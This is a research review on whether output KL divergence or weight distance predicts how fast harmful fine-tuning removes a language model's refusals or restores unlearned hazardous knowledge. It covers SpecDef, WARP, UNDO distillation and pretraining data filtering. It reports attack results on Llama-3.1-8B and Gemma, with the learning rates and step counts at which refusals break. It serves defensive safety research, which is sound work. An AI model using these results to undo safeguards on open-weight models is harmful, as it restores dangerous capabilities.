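- duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies
- adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero

They also change the input weights in directions that never occur in the data, which preserves the outputs only on that data. Language models allow similar changes. In a standard attention layer, for example, only a weighted average separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so we can double one and halve the other without changing the output.

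Some changes that leave a model's outputs identical do not affect fine-tuning. Swapping neurons can change the weights a lot, but it only relabels the neurons. Every unaligned solution has a relabelled counterpart that is as far from the relabelled model as the solution is from the original, and gradient descent follows the same path with the labels exchanged. Two models can therefore have identical outputs, very different weights and exactly the same fragility, so a large distance between their weights does not show that one is harder to fine-tune.

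*Path-SGD* (2015) shows that two networks that differ only by rescaling can compute very different functions after a single gradient update, because the update may greatly enlarge the small weights while hardly changing the large ones. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that in simple two-layer networks, rescaling two matched neurons by ρ and 1/ρ multiplies the speeds at which their input directions turn by ρ² and 1/ρ². If ρ is 10, one neuron's input direction turns 10,000 times as fast as the other's. The paper also shows that if an update rule treats rescaled copies alike, their outputs stay identical throughout training, so the difference depends on the optimiser as well as the weights.

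Braun and colleagues measured a related sensitivity by adding random noise to the weights. In the two-weight model, adding noise with a small variance s² to each weight gives z a variance of about s²(a² + b²), so the sum that determines learning speed also determines sensitivity to noise. Braun and colleagues proved a similar result for two-layer linear networks, where even networks that fit the data equally well can differ in expected loss under weight noise, depending on the size of their hidden activations and output weights.

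They then trained two-layer ReLU networks to recognise handwritten digits and changed them in ways that preserved their outputs. With almost no noise, the changed networks performed as well as the originals. As the noise grew, networks with rescaled, duplicated or added neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals, though duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. These results are about random changes, and the work on safety basins found that a model that tolerates random changes can still lose its refusals when fine-tuned.

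### Small KL and unrelated representations

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee that they are similar inside. Such a guarantee would have helped the KL account, because real models almost never have exactly the same outputs.

Nielsen and colleagues' theorem concerns the last layer. A language model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), called an embedding, and has another vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The logit of y is the dot product f(x)·g(y). Earlier work showed that if two models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then their embeddings f and f′ are related by an invertible linear map, f(x) = A f′(x). Nielsen and colleagues show that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee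 even a nearly linear relation. For any ε > 0, there are two models with a KL divergence below ε whose embeddings are far from any linear relation.

The construction starts with a model whose token vectors all have length ρ and whose embeddings are each closest in angle to the vector of one favoured token. The second model has the same token vectors in shuffled order, with each embedding moved to keep the same angle to its favoured token. Both models give the highest probability to the same token for every input, but they differ in which tokens come second and third. As ρ grows, the favoured token takes nearly all the probability, so this difference adds almost nothing to the KL divergence between the models. In a simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' embeddings, which is 1 if they are linearly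 related, never rose above 0.001.

On a harmful prompt, an aligned model puts nearly all the probability at the start of its answer on a refusal. Two aligned models could therefore have a tiny KL divergence on harmful prompts and still differ in which compliant answer is most likely. This difference could matter in harmful fine-tuning, which raises the probability of compliant answers, because one model may initially give the training examples a far lower probability than the other.

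Nielsen and colleagues (2025) also define a distance that avoids the problem, the log-likelihood variance distance. It divides the two models' log-probabilities by how much they vary, then takes the largest discrepancy between the models across tokens and inputs. An unlikely token counts as much as a likely one, and in the simulation this distance stayed at about 1.32 while KL approached zero. If the distance is at most ε, and the vectors meet certain conditions that keep them varied enough, a measure of dissimilarity between the embeddings is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The dissimilarity cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.00012 for Llama-2-7B, where M is 4,096.

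A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure, the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits, and proves that closeness in this measure implies similar embeddings. KL does limit the logit distance if every token's probability is at least some τ > 0:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 ln(τ)² / τ) · KL

With a vocabulary of 32,000, τ can be at most 1/32,000, which makes the multiplier at least 13.8 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.01 nats would then allow a logit distance of about 370, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

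The theorem shows that dissimilar models with a small KL exist, but not that training tends to produce them. The paper's evidence from trained models is weaker. Two image classifiers trained in the same way had similar test losses (1.19 and 1.18) but arranged their classes differently, with trucks between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned both closer distributions and more similar embeddings, which gives some reason to expect that dissimilar models with a small KL are rarer among large models. The theorem is also about representations rather than fine-tuning, so a further experiment is needed to test whether models with matching outputs respond differently to fine-tuning.

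### Rescaling a large language model

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Their method, SpecDef, is meant to make a released model hard to fine-tune. It splits a few weight matrices into their singular directions, along which each matrix stretches its input by fixed amounts called singular values. It multiplies the largest singular values by a factor α, then adds a layer that cancels the extra stretching. In most of the experiments, SpecDef rescaled the top 25 singular values in five randomly chosen layers.

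The reasoning behind SpecDef resembles the two-weight example. A standard guarantee says that gradient descent brings the gradient below a size ε within about

(L · ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖)² / ε²

steps, where θ₀ is the starting point, θ\* is a point where the gradient is zero, and L is the greatest curvature of the loss. The model's outputs at the start determine neither L nor the weight distance. Rosati and colleagues argue that increasing the distance is not promising, because pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks and earlier attempts to push them away failed. They therefore increase L, and prove that it has a lower bound that rises with the singular values of the weight matrices. High curvature forces the person training the model to use a low learning rate, and below about 10⁻⁶ many language models stop learning altogether.

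Even with α at one billion, scores on the general benchmarks MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC and HellaSwag changed by at most one point, and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, changed by 0.02. These figures do not measure KL divergence, but the construction leaves the function the model computes unchanged apart from rounding errors.

Harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B on examples from the BeaverTails dataset had very different results after the change. The table gives the average number of steps until the harmfulness score passed 60% or the model diverged, followed by the average final score. Rosati and colleagues count a model as diverged once its perplexity doubles, and they ran each setting with three random seeds.

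| Learning rate | Original model | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 293 steps, 62% | 33 steps, 67%, some diverged | 13 steps, 62%, some diverged | 10 steps, 4%, all diverged |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 96 steps, 69% | 13 steps, 60%, some diverged | 10 steps, 28%, some diverged | 10 steps, 2%, all diverged |
| 10⁻⁵ | 63 steps, 65% | 13 steps, 62%, some diverged | 10 steps, 27%, some diverged | 10 steps, 3%, all diverged |
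| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 steps, 75% | 10 steps, 25%, some diverged | 10 steps, 16%, all diverged | 10 steps, 3%, all diverged |

A low step count can mean either that the model quickly became harmful or that it quickly broke. Rosati and colleagues count a collapsed model as a success for the defence. This is reasonable because a collapsed model does not meet an attacker's goal, as Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further*. But large multipliers produce a model that stops working almost as soon as anyone trains it at these learning rates, rather than one that relearns harmful behaviour slowly.

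Smaller multipliers can have the opposite effect. At the lowest learning rate, the original model took 293 steps to pass the threshold, while the three runs with α = 1,000 took 33 on average. Their final scores averaged 67% and varied little, so all three seem to have become harmful about nine times sooner, although at least one had also doubled its perplexity. Rescaling makes the gradients larger, which speeds up training unless the steps are so large that the model diverges. Rosati and colleagues expected this effect and say that small multipliers are not meant to provide protection.

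Their experiments on a removed capability follow the same pattern. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose hazardous biology knowledge had been removed by unlearning and retrained it on that material. The unmodified model passed 60% accuracy in 120 steps at the lowest learning rate and in about 30 at the others. With α = 10,000, every run diverged, and final accuracy was between 19% and 22%. In relearning tests with another optimiser, Muon, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average number of steps from 316 to 140 at the highest learning rate tested, and no run diverged. The number of steps varied greatly between seeds, so this speed-up is less certain than the one for harmful fine-tuning.

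SpecDef is strong evidence that output distance alone does not determine how a model responds to fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about what makes refusal fragile, because it obstructs training on any data, not just harmful data. The modified model also has extra layers, so the two models have different sets of weights and we cannot directly compare their distances to an unaligned solution. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a capable adversary can undo this kind of protection.

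### Moving unlearned weights

SpecDef changes the curvature around a model. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses similar freedom in choosing weights to move a model away from its earlier weights, with the aim of protecting privacy in image classifiers. Most unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, so someone who has the weights from before and after can use the difference to work out which examples the developer removed. WARP makes further weight changes that leave predictions nearly unchanged while increasing the distance from the original weights and shrinking the gradients on the removed examples.

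Maheri and colleagues tested WARP with six unlearning methods. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, test accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. An attacker with access to both sets of weights became worse at identifying removed examples with all six. The attack's AUC, a measure of accuracy that is 0.5 for random guessing, fell from 0.659 to 0.533 for one method but only from 0.721 to 0.705 for another.

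These results show that developers can change the weight distance between an unlearned model and its original without much effect on what the model does. Maheri and colleagues did not test whether the extra distance slows relearning. Relearning may start more slowly, because WARP makes the gradients on removed examples smaller, and a small gradient step reduces the loss in proportion to the squared size of the gradient. But that effect would come from the smaller gradients rather than the distance, since a model could move just as far without them. The main version of WARP also preserves outputs only on the data the model is supposed to retain. Its outputs on the removed examples may change, so it is not a clean case of identical outputs with different weights.

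### Whether ordinary training produces such differences

The two-weight model and SpecDef show that output distance alone does not determine fragility. A weaker version of the KL account could still hold, in which output distance is a good guide to fragility among models trained in the usual way. Ordinary safety training does not multiply singular values by a thousand, and if it rarely produces lopsided weights, models with similar outputs might respond to fine-tuning in much the same way.

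*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives this reply some theoretical support. It compares exact gradient descent with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small sample of data at each step. When one weight can be multiplied by a number and another divided by it without changing the output, as a and b can, exact gradient descent with very small steps preserves a² − b², but stochastic gradient descent drives the pair towards a² = b². Given long enough, stochastic gradient descent would move a model from (40, 0.1) towards the balanced setting. It is unclear how far this happens in a language model trained with Adam over the short course of safety training.

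The evidence from trained language models is mixed. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie et al., 2022) compared models that had the same pretraining loss, produced by training past convergence, enlarging the model or changing the training algorithm. It used simplified datasets on which the models could reach the lowest possible loss. At that loss, their predictions must match the true distribution and therefore each other. The models still performed differently on later tasks, and those in flatter regions of the loss did better. This comes close to showing that ordinary training can produce models with the same outputs but different responses to further training, though the datasets were artificial and the tasks were unrelated to safety.

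*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) did not find the same effect among fine-tuned models. Among runs with the same validation loss, the trace of the Fisher matrix (the sum of its eigenvalues, a common measure of sharpness) did not reliably predict which model performed better. This is evidence against flatness as a general guide to quality after fine-tuning. However, models with the same loss can still give different outputs, and the study measured performance on customers' tasks, not how quickly further training removes a behaviour. Neither study measured refusal, so neither can replace the test of training fresh weights to reproduce an aligned model's outputs.

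## Copying the same outputs into different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models with similar outputs are similarly fragile. They trained two models to copy the outputs of a third model that lacked a particular capability. One copy started from fresh weights, and the other started from a model that already had the capability. When they then trained both copies on the capability, the second regained it much faster than the first learned it. The capabilities tested were Korean text and arithmetic rather than refusal.

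### One teacher and two students

Lee and colleagues first trained a language model with 100 million parameters on about 2 billion tokens, half of them English and half Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on English alone and called it the oracle. Unlearning methods try to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, and the oracle had never seen the Korean text.

They then distilled the oracle into two students, training each to reproduce the oracle's output distribution by minimizing KL(oracle‖student) on equal parts English and Korean documents. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The KL divergence fell close to zero for both, so the student that started with the bilingual weights now predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never learned it.

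Finally, they trained the oracle and both students on Korean text for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, and tested them every five steps. They repeated this at ten learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ and, at each step, compared the models using whichever rate had worked best by then. The student with bilingual weights recovered Korean quickly, while the student with fresh weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same gap appeared at every learning rate.

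An experiment on arithmetic with 300-million-parameter models gave the same result. The original model could do all four operations, and the oracle had learned only addition and subtraction. "Slow" is relative, though, because even the oracle reached 50% on multiplication and division under this attack, according to a co-author in an online discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

For removed capabilities, these results are hard to reconcile with the KL account. The two students had nearly the same outputs, so their outputs were about equally far from the bilingual model's. On Korean text that distance was large, because the bilingual model could predict Korean and the students could not. A capability can therefore return quickly even when a model's outputs are far from those of the model that had it, and we can't use output distance to predict which of two models will relearn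 faster.

The results across learning rates also show that the students differed in more than the overall size of their gradients. Rescaling of the kind used in SpecDef can make one of two identical models learn faster at a given learning rate. If only the overall size had differed, a higher learning rate would have let the slower student catch up, but it stayed behind even at its best rate.

If the students' outputs matched, the difference in speed has to come from the Jacobian. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, have a formula that separates the influence of the outputs from that of the weights. They define a model's relearning delay as its excess loss on the forgotten data, added up over the course of relearning. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that

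delay ≤ (λ_max/λ_min) · (L − L\*)

where L is the loss before relearning starts, L\* is the lowest possible loss, and the λs are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. The outputs determine L but not the ratio of eigenvalues. The formula can't predict relearning times for a language model, however, because the loss is not convex and the smallest eigenvalues are so close to zero that the bound is practically infinite.

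### Other explanations of the gap

The students differed in how much training they had received, as well as in whether they had ever known Korean. One had been through pretraining and then distillation, and the other only through distillation. Perhaps a model with more training learns any new language faster. Training both students on a third language would have tested this, but Lee and colleagues do not report such a test. One reason to doubt this explanation is that the oracle, after 1 billion tokens of training, and the fresh student, after 2 billion, learned Korean at about the same speed.

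Another worry is that outputs which match on sampled text may differ on other text, though the distillation data did include Korean documents of the same kind that the relearning attack used. A more serious problem is that differences on unlikely tokens barely change the KL divergence, and the oracle presumably gives most of the correct Korean tokens a low probability. Suppose the oracle gives the correct next token a probability of 0.001 and a student gives it 0.002, with all the other probabilities slightly lower to compensate. The KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, but the student's loss on that token is 0.69 nats lower than the oracle's. The student with bilingual weights could have kept a similar advantage on Korean despite its near-zero KL, though this seems unlikely to account for the whole gap.

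The models were also small and poorly trained by current standards. The bilingual model's loss on English was 4.94 nats per token, which is equivalent to choosing at random among about 140 tokens. Half of its training data was in the language the researchers later tried to remove, whereas dangerous material is a small part of a real model's training data. It is hard to say which way this biases the result.

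Surprisingly, Korean came back quickly even after distillation had trained the student on as many tokens as pretraining had, at the same peak learning rate. Safety training is usually far shorter than pretraining, but the explanation from training history can apply even when the later stage of training is long, at least for capabilities. Lee and colleagues do not report how far the weights moved. The student may have stayed close to its starting weights, or moved far from them but kept internal features that are useful for Korean.

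### Distilling models that have unlearned

A developer who wants to remove a capability has no oracle to copy. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues therefore used teachers that had learned the capability and then unlearned it, by one of three methods:

- GradDiff raises the model's loss on the unwanted data while keeping its loss on other data low.
- MaxEnt pushes the model's predictions on the unwanted data towards a uniform distribution over all tokens.
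- RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the unwanted data in a random direction, and holds its activations on other data in place.

These methods changed the outputs drastically. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 nats per token, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.45, so the model predicted Korean hardly better than an untrained network would. GradDiff raised the loss on Korean to 35.13, far worse than guessing.

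If the original model's probabilities were well calibrated, its KL divergence from the MaxEnt model was roughly 9 nats per token on Korean text. The divergence was only 2.9 nats over a whole response in the earlier example, where a model went from refusing 5% of harmful requests to refusing 99%. Yet the MaxEnt model relearned Korean quickly. Unlearning had taken only 100 steps, so the model's weights had little time to change even though its outputs changed a lot.

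Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised network of the same design, for as many steps as the original pretraining. The copies relearned both Korean and arithmetic more slowly than their teachers with all three methods. Some were almost as slow as a model that had never seen the unwanted data.

The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had fallen to 62%. The MaxEnt teacher had 1.3% and 80%. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher has a worse trade-off between forgetting and retention.

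One reason may be that a teacher's outputs can reveal a capability it is supposed to lack. In the discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, an author describes a preliminary experiment with short, simple stories, in which the researchers removed the unwanted stories from the distillation data without removing the teacher's knowledge of them. The student still did well on the unwanted stories, apparently because the teacher's probabilities on the remaining ones carried enough information about them. The teacher's outputs therefore determine what a student with fresh weights can learn, but not what a student keeps from the weights it started with.

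### Damaging the weights by degrees

Distilling into random weights costs about as much as pretraining. To make it cheaper, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is random noise like that used to initialise a network, β sets the size of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage. An α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 gives a random initialisation. The damaged network then learns to copy the undamaged one's outputs until it regains 95% of its performance on the data to be kept or has gone through the pretraining data once.

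The students aim at the same outputs but start with different amounts of the old weights, so comparing them is a kind of dose-response test. Lee and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 with β fixed at 0.1, using five random seeds. They scored robustness on a scale where 0 matches the unlearned model and 1 matches a model that never saw the unwanted data. More damage (a higher α) made relearning slower in both domains. The difference became noticeable at an α of 0.2 for Korean and about 0.55 for arithmetic.

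The protection takes a lot of data and compute. With an α of 0.6, the models needed about 35% of their pretraining data to recover in the language experiment and about 20% in the arithmetic one. Matching the robustness of a model retrained without the unwanted data took 60–80% of the compute needed for retraining. A commenter on *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* calculated that even a robustness of 50% took around 30% of the retraining compute. The commenter had expected much stronger results and called this "brutally expensive". An author replied that the exact percentages were less important than the comparison between doses, and that AI companies might have faster ways to distil.

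The dose-response result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because a larger α both moves the starting point further and requires more distillation before the student recovers. The size of the noise made little difference, and shrinking the weights with β at 0 also worked. But shrinking destroys no information, because dividing every weight by 1 − α would restore the unlearned model exactly. The slower relearning must therefore come from the distillation that follows, as the network rebuilds its abilities from weights that no longer work properly. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay by one of the paper's authors, also treats damage as necessary but not sufficient for robust unlearning. The essay suggests that unlearning that is robust and takes little compute may be impossible, but tests of a handful of methods can't support such a strong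 claim.

Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on knowledge closer to what developers worry about. They used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and the WMDP benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions on biology and cybersecurity stand in for hazardous knowledge. After unlearning with MaxEnt or RMU, they shrank the weights by a quarter and distilled. They then tried seven kinds of relearning attack, varied the learning rate for each, and reported the most successful. UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and both unlearning methods.

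However, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 5 points. Other methods designed to resist relearning struck a similar balance between robustness and general ability, so UNDO had no clear advantage here. Larger doses did more harm:

| Share by which the weights shrank (α) | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
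| 0.6 | 0.25 |

MMLU questions have four options, so the last score is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google used to pretrain the model. The drop in MMLU also makes the slower relearning harder to interpret, because a model that is worse at everything may learn hazardous facts more slowly for that reason alone. The experiments on Korean and arithmetic are better evidence, because those students had to recover nearly all their performance on the data to be kept.

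### Leaving the data out of pretraining

Larger models that never saw the unwanted data also provide evidence. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first filtered out documents on topics related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8–9% of documents.

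They then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing protections added after pretraining. One of those protections was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

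The explanation from training history predicts this result, and the model here is 69 times the size of the one that learned Korean. But the test is less clean, because the models differ in their outputs as well as their histories. Before any fine-tuning, the circuit-broken models revealed less on multiple-choice questions, while the filtered models revealed less when the researchers scored each answer separately. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use the passage, but the circuit-broken models mostly could not. A defender of the KL account could therefore attribute the difference in robustness to the difference in outputs. That argument doesn't work for the oracle's two students, because Lee and colleagues made their outputs match before testing how fast they relearned.

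### Removing a capability and training refusal

Nearly all of this evidence is about removed capabilities, whereas a refusing model still has the knowledge it acquired in pretraining. The fresh student had to learn Korean vocabulary and grammar from examples, but fine-tuning a refusing model only has to change whether it answers. This is presumably why ten examples can be enough to remove refusal, while the relearning attack on Korean used 8 million tokens.

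Models still seem to recognize harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) used probes of internal activations to tell harmful from benign requests in three code-writing models. After harmful fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals, the probes in the late layers still had an AUC above 0.97 (0.5 is chance). Recognizing a harmful request just no longer reliably led to a refusal.

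O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a model that another group had pretrained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text. The variants did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge of precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for behavioural tendencies such as complying with harmful requests, which require no particular knowledge. If they are right, a model can quickly learn to comply with harmful requests even if it has never done so before. Fresh weights might then do much less to preserve refusal than to prevent a model from relearning Korean.

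Refusal is also hard to copy using only ordinary documents. A commenter on *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* argues that a refusing model predicts the next word in such documents much as any other model does, so a student trained only on them would learn the teacher's knowledge but little of its refusal. A proper test would therefore have to include conversations with harmful requests in the distillation data. The resulting student would have its teacher's knowledge and refusals without ever having been an unaligned model itself.

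No published study seems to have made such a student and then fine-tuned it to comply. The closest work uses distillation to instil or preserve refusal:

- *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) trains a model on the output probabilities of a refusing teacher while the model is also learning a new task.
- *SafeSteer* (2026) distils refusal from a teacher that the researchers have steered so strongly that it refuses nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student doesn't pick up this habit, which shows how different a teacher and student can remain on some prompts even when distillation has succeeded on others.

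Without a test, researchers can only guess. In the discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one author suggested that refusal would probably transfer to a fresh student and "perhaps even get more robust". One hypothesis behind this is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some harmful, and that safety training selects one. A student that learned only from the selected character might never acquire the others. The author said their results supported this only weakly, and the filtering experiments of O'Brien and colleagues suggest the opposite.

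If the fresh student kept its refusals longer than its teacher, the KL account would fail for refusal, as it does for Korean, because the two models would have the same outputs. If the student lost them just as fast, there would be two possible explanations. Similar outputs might make models similarly fragile, or any model that has learned to answer ordinary requests might need only a little fine-tuning to answer harmful ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary the students' outputs as well as their starting weights.

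## Which distance predicts what fine-tuning destroys or restores

Nobody has run the distillation test for refusal, but several groups have looked for a measure of how far a model has moved that predicts the effects of fine-tuning. One found that KL predicts how much a model forgets, and that the size of the weight change is a poor guide. Another found that weight distance predicts whether unlearned material comes back. A third found that weight distance predicts this poorly, and that which weights moved matters more. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the first group studied the damage done by a finished fine-tuning run, while the other two studied how easily suppressed material returns, which is the subject of the KL account.

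### Forgetting old skills

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, investigated why reinforcement learning makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning, even when both teach the new task equally well. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry or tool use and measured forgetting by the drop in its scores on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning hardly changed those scores, even without a KL penalty, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them.

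Finding what predicts the loss of earlier abilities takes far more training runs than are practical with a language model, so the experiment used a small network. The network first learned two tasks from 500 images each: classifying pictures of clothing, and labeling a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, for example, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct. The network was then fine-tuned on digits alone to measure how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Many output distributions are equally correct on the digit task, so two runs could score the same on it even if their outputs had moved very different distances from the starting network's.

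For each measure of change, a quadratic curve was fitted to predict forgetting, using about 500 runs and checkpoints for each of five training methods. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Change from the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start‖fine-tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned‖start) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
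| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 norm (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The weight measures may have done badly because they count movement along flat directions, which need not cause forgetting. Weighting by the Fisher matrix should correct for this, and Shenfeld and colleagues computed that matrix on the old task. The weighted measure still reached only 0.58, perhaps because the runs moved the weights too far for the quadratic approximation to hold. The table leaves out the plain Euclidean distance between weights, which the studies of relearning use.

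In the language models, the KL curve had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

### Choosing labels that minimise KL

KL and forgetting could rise together because something else causes both, so Shenfeld and colleagues also changed KL directly. For each digit, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the starting network's label distribution, and drew training labels from it. They call this an oracle distribution, but it is unrelated to the oracle model that never saw Korean.

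The calculation amounts to deleting the wrong labels and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Suppose the starting network, given an image of a 4, assigns each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The oracle distribution assigns each even digit 0.2, so KL(oracle‖start) is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. One of the ordinary labelings trained the network to answer 0 for every even digit, and its divergence is ln(1/0.18), or about 1.71 nats.

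Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the oracle labels, but about as much when it used data from a network trained by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the choice of algorithm matters mainly through its effect on the distribution the model learns.

However, the test doesn't separate distance in outputs from distance in weights. The first round of training had already used random labels of the correct parity, so the oracle labels almost exactly match what the network already does. Such labels produce small gradients, so the weights probably moved less too.

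Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a large KL on the new task should damage old skills. They offer one clue: the training steps that changed KL most also tended to point in the direction that raises the loss on clothing, the old task. The two tasks may depend on some of the same steep directions in weight space, so a step that strongly affects one also affects the other. If so, a large KL on the new task would accompany the damage without causing it, and how well it predicts forgetting would depend on how much the tasks overlap.

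Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained small Llama and Qwen models on three tasks by three methods. Across the 18 results, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line accounts for only about 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting for every model and task. But between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the larger KL caused more forgetting in only two of six cases.

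KL also predicts forgetting poorly across tasks. The Llama model reached a KL of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game and forgot nothing, while the Qwen model reached only 3.0 after supervised fine-tuning on MMLU questions and lost 14 points on other tasks. *Retaining by Doing* estimated each KL from just 100 examples, but the resulting noise can hardly explain gaps this large. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) still assumes the law from *RL's Razor* in a proof about forgetting.

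### Unlearned images that come back

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied how removed material returns in image classifiers. In their main experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then tried to make it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a network can recognise a typical aeroplane without having trained on that picture, so its accuracy on typical pictures would reveal little about whether it had unlearned them.

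A network retrained from scratch without the 500 pictures classified about half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods lowered the original network's accuracy on them to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned networks on the retained images alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at about 50%.

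SCRUB, one of the methods that failed, trains the network to match the original's outputs on retained images while maximising its output distance from the original, measured by KL divergence, on the forgotten ones. If a large output distance protected against relearning, SCRUB should have resisted it.

Weight distance was a better guide. The networks that recovered most easily had moved only a short way from their original weights, and the more resistant ones had generally moved further. Siddiqui and colleagues also tested linear mode connectivity, which concerns the straight line between two models in weight space:

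θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂, with t running from 0 to 1

Two models are linearly connected if the loss at every point on this line is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of the losses at its two ends. If the loss rises above that average anywhere on the line, there is a barrier between the models. There was no barrier between the original network and the SCRUB network, but there were barriers between the original and both the retrained network and the more resistant unlearned networks.

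Siddiqui and colleagues then built three unlearning methods on these findings:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retained images.
- Weight Dist Reg maximises the Euclidean distance from the original weights while keeping the loss on retained images low.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and the new network, to put a barrier between them.

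Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved the weights furthest and resisted relearning much better than earlier methods. CBFT created a larger barrier than other methods, but it moved the weights less and was less resistant. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore consider weight distance a more reliable predictor of resistance than barrier size. The results held for a larger network and two other image datasets, but the most resistant networks also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

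The conclusion comes from comparing plots of a dozen methods rather than from a fitted correlation. The relearning test may also exaggerate the importance of distance. It ran for ten passes over the data, about 3,900 steps, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. If the optimiser was Adam, as in the original training, no weight could move much more than 0.04, even if every step pushed it in the same direction. Weight Distortion had already moved a typical weight by about half that, so a short attack might fail only because it cannot move the weights far enough. A higher learning rate would test this. Weight Distortion also damages the network and then rebuilds it, as UNDO does, and the damage may matter more than the distance.

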